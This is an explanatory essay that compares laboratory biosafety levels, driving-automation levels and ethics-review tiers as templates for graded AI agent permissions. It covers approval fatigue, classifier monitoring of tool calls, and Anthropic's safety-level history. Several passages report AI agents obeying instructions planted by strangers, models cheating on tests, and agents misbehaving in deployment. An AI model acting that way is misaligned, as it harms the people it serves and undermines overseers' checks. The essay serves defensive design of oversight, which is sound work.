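# Biosafety levels, driving-automation levels and research-ethics review as models for AI agent permissions

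## Graded schemes and what an AI agent can be permitted to do

A graded scheme sorts a risky activity into a few classes and attaches duties to each. Microbiology laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, carmakers describe driving features by six levels of automation, and research-ethics boards sort studies on people into three categories of review. Organisations that run AI agents have begun to write similar schemes to set what an agent may do on its own, what it may do with a person's approval, and what it may not do at all. Many of these schemes date from 2026, while the manual behind the laboratory levels first appeared in 1984, so the older fields are an obvious place to look for models.

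### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions through tools as well as produce text. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as "send email" or "read file". The model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives the details, such as an email's recipient, subject and message. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next call. Any check on what the agent may do has to happen somewhere in this loop, usually before the software runs the call.

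The field has no agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that depends on a language model directing its own steps and tool use. They point out that people use "agent" both for a program that only calls a tool and for one that pursues a long objective alone. A broad definition is safer for setting permissions, because a payment leaves the account whether or not the software that made it counts as autonomous.

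General-purpose agents are the hard cases, because nobody has fixed their tasks and surroundings in advance. They are already ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely used AI agents.

A hypothetical charity of 40 people uses an AI office agent. The agent reads a shared inbox, edits files on a shared drive, emails people outside the charity, and pays invoices of up to $500. It takes about 200 actions on a working day. A small organisation could plausibly want all four abilities in one piece of software.

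### Affordances and permissions

An affordance is something an AI agent can technically do in its surroundings, such as send email or spend money. A permission is an affordance that the responsible people have decided the agent may use, under certain conditions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI systems, gives the example of an AI system that has the access it needs to read posts on a social media site but lacks permission to publish any. Somebody may also authorise an AI system to publish without giving it access to the site. This has no effect until somebody supplies the access, perhaps long after everyone has forgotten the authorisation.

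Suppose the charity's bank login would allow a payment of $5,000. Paying $5,000 is then an affordance of the office agent, and the $500 limit is only a permission. How effective that limit is depends on where the charity sets it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an AI agent can do from the role its instructions assign to it and from the authority it actually holds, and argues that instructions may steer behaviour but do not by themselves create an enforceable boundary. Its example is a research assistant that could put together a valid order to a stockbroker but is not authorized to place it. If the $500 limit is only a sentence in the office agent's instructions, the agent could still pay more, whereas a cap at the bank would block the payment.

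The *Playbook* recommends that deployers first ask whether the task needs an affordance at all, then list every action the affordance would make possible, and finally use permissions to limit those actions to the minimum the task needs. Security engineers know this last step as the principle of least privilege. The *Playbook* acknowledges that every restriction also removes some of the usefulness that led people to deploy the system.

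### Why deployers use tiers

In principle, the most cautious approach is for a person to judge every action separately. At thirty seconds each, reviewing the office agent's 200 daily actions would take an hour and forty minutes. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal AI agent of the same name, says permissions need grading because requiring approval for every tool call would make the software unusable in practice.

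People judge permission prompts poorly, which is a bigger problem than the cost. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A supervisor at the charity would reach the fiftieth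 prompt a quarter of the way through the day.

The testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was offering a product to replace manual approval. People guarding their own files may well do better. The direction of the result is still consistent with interviews and a survey of software practitioners; *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that their monitoring of AI agents varied with trust, time and fatigue. People who tire of prompts also create their own crude permission scheme, which in effect has one tier and which nobody designed. At some point, 62% of Claude Code users had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, through which a program can do nearly anything on a computer.

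A serious objection to this argument is that software can judge the actions instead of a person. Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is a classifier, a second piece of AI software that examines each tool call. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), with no decline over long sessions. Judging every action afresh is therefore feasible, but somebody still has to specify what the classifier should look for. Anthropic aimed it at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and set apart a class, including sending secrets to outsiders, that it should never approve. The company also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These rules sort actions into grades with duties attached, so the classifier takes over the repetitive checking but still relies on grades set beforehand.

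A deployer also cannot rely on AI agents to grow more careful as the stakes rise. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark, run on 16 models, that included planted instructions from people without authority over the task. AI agents carried out 45.9% of these instructions when the action was reversible and stayed with the user, 34.0% when it deleted something or sent it away, and 44.8% when it moved money or gave out a password or similar credential.

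A tier is a grade of permission for an AI agent. Tiers let the responsible people decide once, in advance and without time pressure, what an agent may do, and keep human attention for the few actions that merit it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) assigns each of fifteen common office permissions, such as reading email, emailing outsiders and querying a database, to one of three tiers: refused by default, granted with a justification, or allowed by default. Reading a file that the user has uploaded is allowed by default, while exporting a file needs a justification.

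### The four parts of a graded scheme

Any graded scheme has something to grade, a test that assigns the grade, duties that come with it, and someone who decides and revises. *SemaClaw* is a simple example. It grades tools by whether they can affect anything outside the AI agent's own internal workspace. Internal tools run freely, while external tools require asking the user each time. The developers drew the line between internal and external tools, and the user decides on each external call.

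Designers of permission schemes disagree most about what to grade. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* grades individual calls, and *Dynamic Capability Scoping* grades permissions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) grades the whole AI agent by how many steps it takes between human checkpoints, how recoverable its actions are, and how much its failure could affect. Under that scheme, an AI agent that makes irreversible payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

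*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that actions can be safe individually but dangerous together, so grading each action separately can miss a risk. For example, an AI agent that can both read the charity's inbox and write to outsiders could forward a donor's bank details to a stranger, though either action alone is fairly harmless. Grading the whole AI agent catches the combination, but it also subjects even the mildest action to the duties that suit the worst one, which increases the number of prompts again. Neither approach seems right for every case, and a scheme may need both.

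A test is most useful when two people who apply it separately reach the same grade. They are much more likely to agree on whether a tool reaches outside the workspace than on whether it is risky.

The grade is more than a label because it carries duties. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* uses the tier to set the required containment. It concludes that catching a harm afterwards is not enough when the harm is irreversible and larger than the organisation is willing to bear. It requires that either the AI agent not hold the permission, or the action pass through a separate route outside the AI agent, with its own authorisation.

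The last part, revision, is easy to neglect because a scheme works for a while without it. The *Playbook* advises deployers to reassess at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. For AI agents, that could be often. Anthropic changed the default permission mode of Claude Code in August 2026 and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The older fields revise their schemes more slowly. US research rules require the government to evaluate its list of studies eligible for quicker review at least every eight years, and a Michigan State University presentation on the biosafety manual describes the manual's revision as "as needed with no ongoing review".

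### Three schemes from other fields

Biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health. Each of the four levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, is a set of laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features. According to CDC training material, the choice of level depends on the microbe and the work that the laboratory does with it. The manual is advisory, although some people use it as regulation, according to its foreword.

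*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). SAE International prepared this revision with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A level applies to the driving feature in use at a given moment, not to the car.

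The rules for ethics review are legally binding, at least for research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. Under *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a study on people may be exempt, may qualify for expedited review by one or a few experienced members of an institutional review board (IRB), or must go before the full board. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the list of research eligible for expedited review, and warns that inclusion does not by itself make a study low-risk (HHS, 1998).

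| Scheme | Issuer | What receives the grade | Number of grades | What people use the grade to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | CDC and NIH | Laboratory work with a given microbe | 4 | What barriers the work needs |
| Driving-automation levels | SAE International, with ISO | A driving feature while in use | 6 | Who watches the road and who takes over |
| Ethics review | US federal government | A study on people | 3 | How much scrutiny comes before the start |

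The numbers do not carry over from one scheme to another because the last column differs from row to row. BSL-4 applies the heaviest precautions to the most dangerous microbes. Level 4 in driving means high automation, which describes how the work is divided between person and machine, not how dangerous it is. An AI agent "at level 4" could therefore need either the strongest containment or hardly any supervision. Designs for AI agents already have a similar problem. Tier 1 is the strictest tier in *Dynamic Capability Scoping* and the mildest in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*.

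### Reversibility, reach and third parties

Reversibility is whether people can restore the state before an action, at what cost and how soon. For example, a guest might be able to cancel a hotel booking for free today, for the price of a night tomorrow, and not at all once the stay is over. Reversibility is harder to judge in software, because restoring a record may not undo its effects elsewhere. If the office agent sends an email and then deletes its copy, the folder looks as it did before, but the recipient still has the message. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, sorts effects into four grades: those that only read, those the software can fully reverse, those where it can restore the agent's own state but the outside world may already have seen the result, and those that are irreversible. A tool with several effects takes the grade of its least reversible one.

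Reach is how many systems and people an action can affect. Engineers often use "blast radius" to mean much the same thing. A wrong quantity in a printed cookbook can spoil far more dinners than the same error in one family's copy of the recipe. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores systems and people separately, each on three levels. The levels for systems range from one internal system to systems outside the organisation, and those for people range from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public. Separate scores are useful because an AI agent with access to only one system can still affect many people, for example by writing to everyone on a mailing list.

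A third party is someone who is affected by an AI agent but neither runs it nor agreed to deal with it. The charity's staff run the office agent, so they are not third parties. Neither is a supplier who knowingly agrees to send invoices to an AI agent, though a supplier who believes a bookkeeper opens the mail may well be one. The clearest case is someone whom another person mentions in an email to the shared inbox, such as a neighbour in difficulty. The office agent then holds that neighbour's name and circumstances and could pass them on.

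## How a laboratory chooses a biosafety level

A biosafety level applies to planned work with a pathogen, and the pathogen itself is classified separately by risk group. Depending on the work, a pathogen in risk group 3 may need a laboratory above or below BSL-3, although people often assume that the two numbers match because both scales run from 1 to 4.

### Risk groups

A risk group describes how dangerous a pathogen is in itself. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions that US agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO) accept. Group 1 microbes are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Group 2 pathogens, such as *Salmonella*, cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 pathogens cause serious or lethal disease for which prevention or treatment may exist.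 Prevention or treatment usually does not exist for group 4 pathogens, such as Ebola virus. Only group 4 counts as a high risk to both the individual and the community.

The grouping therefore depends on the state of medicine as well as on the microbe. It also depends on the country. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) note in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* that countries often consider local factors, such as whether a disease already circulates there. Some pathogens in their review belonged to group 2 in one country and group 3 in another.

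NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft biosafety policy for US laboratories, requires an assessment of any microbe missing from the lists, based on its own properties and its relationship to listed microbes. An unlisted microbe does not fall into group 1 by default.

### What each level adds

Each level keeps the requirements of the level below and adds more.

| Level | Practices | Equipment | Building |
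|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Hand-washing, no food or drink, regular cleaning of work surfaces | Coat, gloves and eye protection as needed; work on an open bench | A door and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Specific training with pathogens; restricted entry during work | Safety cabinet for any step that could cause a splash or an aerosol | Self-closing, lockable doors |
| BSL-3 | All handling of the pathogen inside a cabinet | Solid-front gowns; respirators where the assessment calls for them | Two doors in a row, sealed windows, inward airflow |
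| BSL-4 | Change of clothes on the way in, shower on the way out | Sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone with its own ventilation and filtered exhaust |

An aerosol is a cloud of particles small enough to float and reach the lungs. A safety cabinet is a ventilated workspace that draws these particles away from the user and filters them out. Many of the requirements BSL-2 adds concern people. *Biosafety Level 2 Criteria Based on Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* requires scientists who are competent with infectious material to supervise the staff.

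At BSL-3 the building becomes a second barrier, which protects people outside the room if something escapes the cabinet. Iowa State University's *Biosafety Manual* requires air to flow from clean areas towards contaminated ones. According to FacilitiesNet's *Federal Publication Is a Primary Reference for Bio-Safety Standards*, the airflow must not reverse even if the fans or power fail. Anthropic later borrowed the idea of numbered levels with increasing safeguards for its AI Safety Levels.

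High-containment laboratories are scarce. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. Counts of BSL-4 laboratories range from 43 to 110, and there is no international register to confirm the number. Choosing a higher level than the work needs therefore reduces the number of places that can do it.

### The six steps in the US manual

The US manual, the BMBL, bases the choice on a risk assessment of the planned protocol. Its foreword on the CDC website explains that no single document could identify every possible combination of risks and precautions. The sixth edition organises the assessment into six steps, as ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* describes:

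1. Identify the hazards of the pathogen. Assessors ask how it infects people, how small a dose is enough, how severe the disease is, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The risk group is useful here as a starting point.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedure. Needles pierce gloves, shaking or spinning a tube can create an aerosol, animals bite, and large cultures make for large spills.
3. Choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions. A team handling a respiratory virus might, for example, stay at BSL-2 and add respirators.
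4. Submit the assessment for review before work begins. The reviewers include biosafety professionals, experts on the subject and the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), the local body that reviews laboratory work with biological hazards.
5. Check that the staff are proficient and that the safety equipment works. Proficiency includes recognising hazards and knowing what to do in an emergency, according to Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups*.
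6. Reassess regularly, and update the laboratory's manuals when procedures or equipment change.

The order of the last three steps in Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022) is a little odd. Review comes fourth, so on a literal reading the reviewers could approve a plan before anyone has confirmed that the staff can carry it out. NIH's draft policy would fix this by having the committee also review training and expertise.

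Genetic modification complicates the first step, because the altered organism may not be on any list. Under the draft, assessors should begin with the risks of the parent organism and then consider what the modification does. For an organism built from several sources, they should initially assume that every genetic sequence works as it did in its original host. They must also consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than any of its sources.

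### One virus, three kinds of containment

COVID-19 testing shows how much the procedure matters. WHO (2021) notes that rapid tests, PCR and virus isolation took place in settings with very different containment, from sites outside laboratories to laboratories with heightened precautions.

In a rapid test, someone puts a swab into a small amount of liquid and drips the liquid onto a strip. The test does not grow the virus, so the sample contains only what was already in the patient's nose or throat. PCR, the standard laboratory test, detects the virus by copying fragments of its genetic material. A technician typically adds chemicals that break the virus apart, and the copied fragments cannot infect anyone, so most of the risk is in opening and preparing the sample. In virus isolation, the technician puts the sample on living cells so that the virus multiplies, which produces far more live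 virus than the swab held.

Step 1 gives nearly the same answer for all three, so the difference between them comes from step 2. A European Union directive of June 2020 put the virus in risk group 3. It required containment level 3, Europe's counterpart to BSL-3, for growing the virus, but allowed level 2 for diagnostic work that did not involve growing it. A laboratory that chose its level by risk group alone would have needed a BSL-3 suite to run PCR tests, at a time when countries needed millions of tests.

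### Why WHO dropped the numbered levels

Earlier editions of WHO's manual classified pathogens by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. The foreword to WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) says this led people to think that a pathogen's risk group determined the laboratory's biosafety level. The manual gives the counterexample of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to the staff until they come into contact with the blood. WHO defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of an incident and the severity of the harm. The likelihood depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff as well as the pathogen's characteristics.

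The fourth edition has three sets of measures instead of four levels. Core requirements, such as good technique, training and waste treatment, apply to every laboratory, even where the risk is minimal. If the assessment shows that these cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the laboratory adds heightened control measures. Maximum containment measures are for very high-risk work, especially where an exposure or release could be catastrophic. An assessment can also show that the work should not go ahead.

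The change mostly affects the middle of the scale. BSL-3 is a fixed set of measures, whereas under WHO's approach a laboratory selects heightened measures to suit the particular risk. It might add a safety cabinet and respirators without rebuilding its ventilation. WHO had poorer countries in mind, and argues that this flexibility lets laboratories make better use of limited resources.

The approach is more demanding to apply. Blacksell and colleagues list the obstacles as resistance to change, unfamiliarity with the methods, and inconsistent tolerance and perception of risk. Two careful laboratories could assess the same work and choose different precautions, which a graded scheme is supposed to prevent. To address this, WHO says assessments must follow a standard, systematic method, and it supplies templates. Garbuglia and colleagues consider the existing differences between countries a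 safety problem and want an independent international body to audit laboratories.

The United States still uses numbered biosafety levels, but under its manual the choice of level depends on the work. This seems a reasonable compromise, because "BSL-3" is a convenient name for a known set of barriers, and an inspector can check whether a room has them. Problems arise when people use the number instead of assessing the work.

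### A dispute over bird flu

Experts who agree on the facts can still disagree about the level. In 2011 the public learned that two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Both teams had worked at BSL-3 with extra precautions.

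Critics thought this was too low. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, and hardly anyone was immune, so a single escape could in principle have started a pandemic. Defenders replied that vaccines and antiviral drugs against H5N1 existed, and the availability of such countermeasures is a large part of the difference between risk groups 3 and 4. In 2012 Canada's public health agency assigned such viruses to its highest containment level. The United States settled on BSL-3 with enhancements, and NIH's 2026 draft would keep that requirement, together with an occupational health plan for staff.

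The main question was how much weight to give a very unlikely but extremely bad outcome. The six steps require somebody to consider likelihood and severity, but they include no rule for weighing one against the other.

### What the infection records show

Nobody has a complete count of laboratory infections, so it is hard to say how well the scheme works. Blacksell and colleagues searched a medical literature database and several collections of incident reports for cases published in English, Chinese or German between January 2000 and September 2021. The 94 eligible reports described 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths. The researchers also found 16 accidental escapes of pathogens, which they counted separately. Later accounts sometimes merge the two counts. Garbuglia and colleagues, for example, describe 309 infections and escapes combined.

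In the review, procedural errors caused 69.3% of the infections, needlestick injuries 7.4% and spills 7.1%. The cause of another 9.1% was unknown. "Procedural error" includes both suspected and confirmed breaches, and covers inadequate training, sniffing a culture dish, and choosing the wrong protective equipment. The review therefore cannot show how often a laboratory chose unsuitable containment and how often it chose suitable containment but staff did not follow the rules.

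One bacterium also raises the percentage considerably. *Salmonella* Typhimurium infected 154 of the 309 people, 109 of them in a single outbreak among students and staff in US teaching and clinical laboratories, and the researchers attributed 150 of the 154 cases to procedural errors. Procedural errors account for 64 of the other 155 infections, or 41%. A newer, broader review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024 and concluded that most causes were unknown or under-reported. It still identified needlestick injuries and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment as major risk factors. Human error is probably the main problem, but 69% is not a reliable estimate of its share.

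Group 2 pathogens caused 81% of the 309 infections, and group 4 pathogens caused three. Far more people handle group 2 pathogens, and the review does not count the people or hours at each level, so these figures cannot show whether BSL-2 work is the most dangerous. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that people may also perceive less risk in such work, while stricter requirements limit how many can be exposed to groups 3 and 4.

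By contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved group 3 pathogens, and 12 reached the outside environment. In the worst case, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease. A scheme judged only by the number of incidents would focus on students with *Salmonella* and overlook escapes like the one in Lanzhou.

These figures depend largely on what people chose to publish. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, and 238 of the 309 infections were in the United States, which probably reflects reporting as much as safety. Canada's national surveillance system for laboratory incidents allows a rough check. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in almost 22 years of publications. *Laboratory-acquired infections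 in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in six years, so the published reports missed at least six infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens, which suggests that training alone will not eliminate these infections.

Infections may well have become rarer since the mid-twentieth century. A survey of about 5,000 US laboratories, published in 1951, found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. But that survey used questionnaires, while the recent reviews counted published cases, so the totals are not comparable. Diagnostic methods have also improved, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of biosafety levels.

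Individual cases show more about how the procedure fails. In 2003 a researcher in Singapore caught SARS in a BSL-3 laboratory. Investigators found SARS virus in a sample of West Nile virus, along with poor record-keeping and insufficient training. In 2014 a CDC laboratory contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the dangerous H5N1 strain and shipped it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake. In both cases, any assessment of the samples would have gone wrong at step 1, because the staff did not know which pathogens they contained. Working at the highest level does not guarantee safety either, since another of the 2003 SARS infections occurred in a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan.

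### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

In the United States, federal oversight of this work has long depended on whether it involves recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning genetic material that people have joined together or made artificially. The NIH Guidelines, which go back nearly 50 years, cover research that does, and NIH-supported institutions must follow them as a condition of funding. The Guidelines may not cover a team that grows an unmodified group 3 pathogen, even though they cover one that inserts a gene into a much milder microbe.

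NIH released its proposed replacement on August 19, 2026. The draft covers biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves a disease-causing microbe, a genetically modified cell, virus or organism, a toxin, or a prion (a misfolded protein that can spread disease). Because the list still includes genetic modification, the draft only partly shifts from regulating techniques to regulating hazards, but research would no longer have to involve genetic modification to be covered. The draft excludes plants, although the current rules require committee approval for some research on modified plants.

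The draft sorts research into three categories of oversight. Both NIH and the IBC must approve the riskiest or most uncertain work, such as research on a newly discovered pathogen for which the BMBL has no minimum containment recommendation. The full IBC reviews most of the rest, including research on unmodified group 3 and 4 pathogens. One IBC member or a small subgroup may approve listed lower-risk work, including research on unmodified group 2 pathogens, modified group 1 microbes and well-characterised cell lines. A delegated reviewer can refer a case to the full committee and must notify it of every approval. The current rules do not permit this delegation, according to a comparison NIH (2026) published with the draft. The draft also changes the rules for lowering containment and reporting incidents.

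Before the draft appeared, ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, urged NIH to adopt a single approach based on risk and to avoid duplicating existing rules. The draft would partly do this by allowing work under another federal agency's oversight to proceed under that agency once it has the necessary approvals. Public comments closed on October 19. NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for fall 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, and until then the old Guidelines remain in force.

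The draft's list for delegated review would let one person approve research on unmodified group 2 pathogens, even though group 2 pathogens caused four in five of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues counted. That is still more review than the Guidelines require, because they do not cover unmodified microbes. A research policy would also not have applied to most of the teaching and clinical laboratories where the large *Salmonella* outbreak began.

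## Choosing containment for an AI agent by the laboratory method

An assessor who follows the laboratory method examines the model first, then the task and the tools, then the people who will run the AI agent, and chooses the barriers last. A charity that considers only a model's reputation makes the same mistake as a laboratory that considers only an organism's risk group.

### Assessing the office agent

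The model takes the place of the pathogen in step 1 of the US manual. The assessor needs to know how often the model cheats, meaning that it passes a check on its work without doing the work properly. The assessor also needs to know how readily it obeys instructions that a stranger has planted in an email or a web page (prompt injection). The model's general ability is a poor guide to either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. According to CyberScoop, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and the researchers blamed training methods.

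Step 2 covers the task and the tools. Anyone can send text to the office agent's shared inbox. The shared drive presumably holds records about donors and staff. The email tool can send to any address, and the payment tool moves real money.

An assessor should work from the AI agent's list of tools rather than from a description of its job, because the tools limit what it can do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that users can extend with "skills", which are written descriptions of how to reach a goal. The model chooses the tool calls as it follows a skill, so the same skill can produce different actions depending on the context, the model and the task. Some of these AI agents can also install new skills that bring their own tools, or modify their own code. Either change makes the assessor's list out of date, and the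 simplest remedy is to block installation.

Staff competence comes fifth in the US manual, after the choice of level. It makes more sense for a small organisation to consider it earlier, because it determines which barriers will work. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used AI agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest skills. Running the software securely took detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. A charity of 40 people may well have nobody with that knowledge. A practical test is whether a named member of staff can restore yesterday's version of the shared drive, cancel the office agent's bank login, and find out which emails it sent last Tuesday. That person should do all of this once before the agent starts work.

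The charity then has to reconcile the three assessments. The task determines how much access the AI agent needs, and the model and the staff determine how much is tolerable. If the task needs more access than is tolerable, the charity can remove a tool, change the model or train its staff. The BMBL has no formula for this judgement, and a formula for AI agents is also unlikely.

### A ladder of barriers

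The ladder below is an illustration, not a published standard. It sorts actions mainly by whether anyone can undo them.

| Rung | What the AI agent can do | Barriers | Example at the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on copies in a disposable workspace | No network and no passwords; staff delete the workspace afterwards | Sorting a copied folder of old invoices |
| 2 | Read live data and approved websites | Read-only accounts, a list of permitted sites, a log of what the AI agent opens | Finding last year's grant letter for a colleague |
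| 3 | Change live data and spend small sums | Version history, a tested way to undo changes, spending caps outside the AI agent's control | Editing a file; paying a known supplier |
| 4 | Take irreversible or public actions | A separate path outside the AI agent, with its own authorisation | Emailing an outsider; paying a new supplier |

The rungs resemble biosafety levels in that riskier work carries heavier duties. But laboratory containment gets tighter from BSL-1 to BSL-4, whereas each higher rung adds openings to the AI agent's containment and relies more on controls over those openings. An unfamiliar model therefore belongs on rung 1, which has the fewest openings, even though an unfamiliar pathogen may need a high-numbered laboratory.

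The office agent as a whole is on rung 4 because it can email strangers. But the charity can put each tool behind the barrier for its own rung, so that not every file edit has to go through the separate path. Reading the inbox and the drive is on rung 2, and editing files is on rung 3 as long as the drive keeps old versions.

Payments are less clear, because a bank may be unable to recover a transfer. A cap limits the loss without making it reversible, which seems good enough for small payments to suppliers the charity already knows. But the office agent's $500 limit applies to each invoice. At 200 actions a day, an AI agent that only paid invoices could spend $100,000 in a day without breaking the rule, so rung 3 needs a daily cap as well, and the bank should enforce both. A payment to a new supplier belongs on rung 4, since a false invoice is an obvious way to steal from the charity.

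Outgoing email also belongs on rung 4. The office agent could write drafts into a folder, and a separate program that holds the mail password would send them once someone with authority released them. The charity could authorise a fixed receipt to anyone who writes in, without a person reading each message, since the receipt contains nothing from the files. The receipt is as irreversible as any other email, so reversibility cannot be the only test.

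Some evidence suggests that the top level deserves most of the effort. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 79% as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17% as costly to recover from, and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports. They also come from places such as GitHub, where programmers discuss software, so the shares for office work could be quite different.

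### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The best-known borrowing from biosafety is Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The ASLs concern catastrophic risks from whole models, such as help with biological weapons, so a charity could not use them to decide which agents may send email. Their history is still useful to anyone writing a permission scheme, because Anthropic has had to revise them repeatedly.

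The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic (2026) recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces at the time. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, which the company hoped to define once it understood more capable models better.

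In 2023 "ASL" could refer either to a model or to the safeguards around it. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, much as biosafety separates risk groups from biosafety levels. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "ASL" then meant only a group of safeguards, and new "Capability Thresholds" described what a model could do. Anthropic wanted to attach safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model.

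Anthropic loosened other rules at the same time. Its original policy required tests every three months, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) judged that the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because a fixed test could miss a new risk or set off safeguards too early. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for each next level in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

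Anthropic says the levels led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But it found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

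In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company still uses ASLs to describe its existing protections and promises to maintain or improve those at ASL-3, but it now considers a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument, at each threshold, that the risk is under control. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

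Thresholds are still difficult to write. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and revised it again in July, saying it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision, version 3.4, was the policy's ninth version in less than three years, whereas the US laboratory manual has had six editions since 1984.

### Comparison with WHO, and the critics

The rewrite resembles WHO's move away from numbered levels, and both changes make organisations harder to compare. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

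The resemblance is limited, though. WHO does not run the laboratories that use its manual, whereas Anthropic wrote the new rules for itself, under commercial pressure, and weakened a promise. The old policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new policy limits that commitment to particular situations, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

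In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund consider this the most worrying change because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also note that some people have lost trust in the company's commitments, and fear that other developers will weaken theirs without offering anything in return. The new reports still depend largely on Anthropic judging its own progress.

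They are still fairly favourable overall. They think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep, and they point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting this would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Anyone who grades an AI agent and also wants to use it has the same incentive. At the charity, the manager waiting for the office agent to answer the inbox should probably not decide how risky the agent is.

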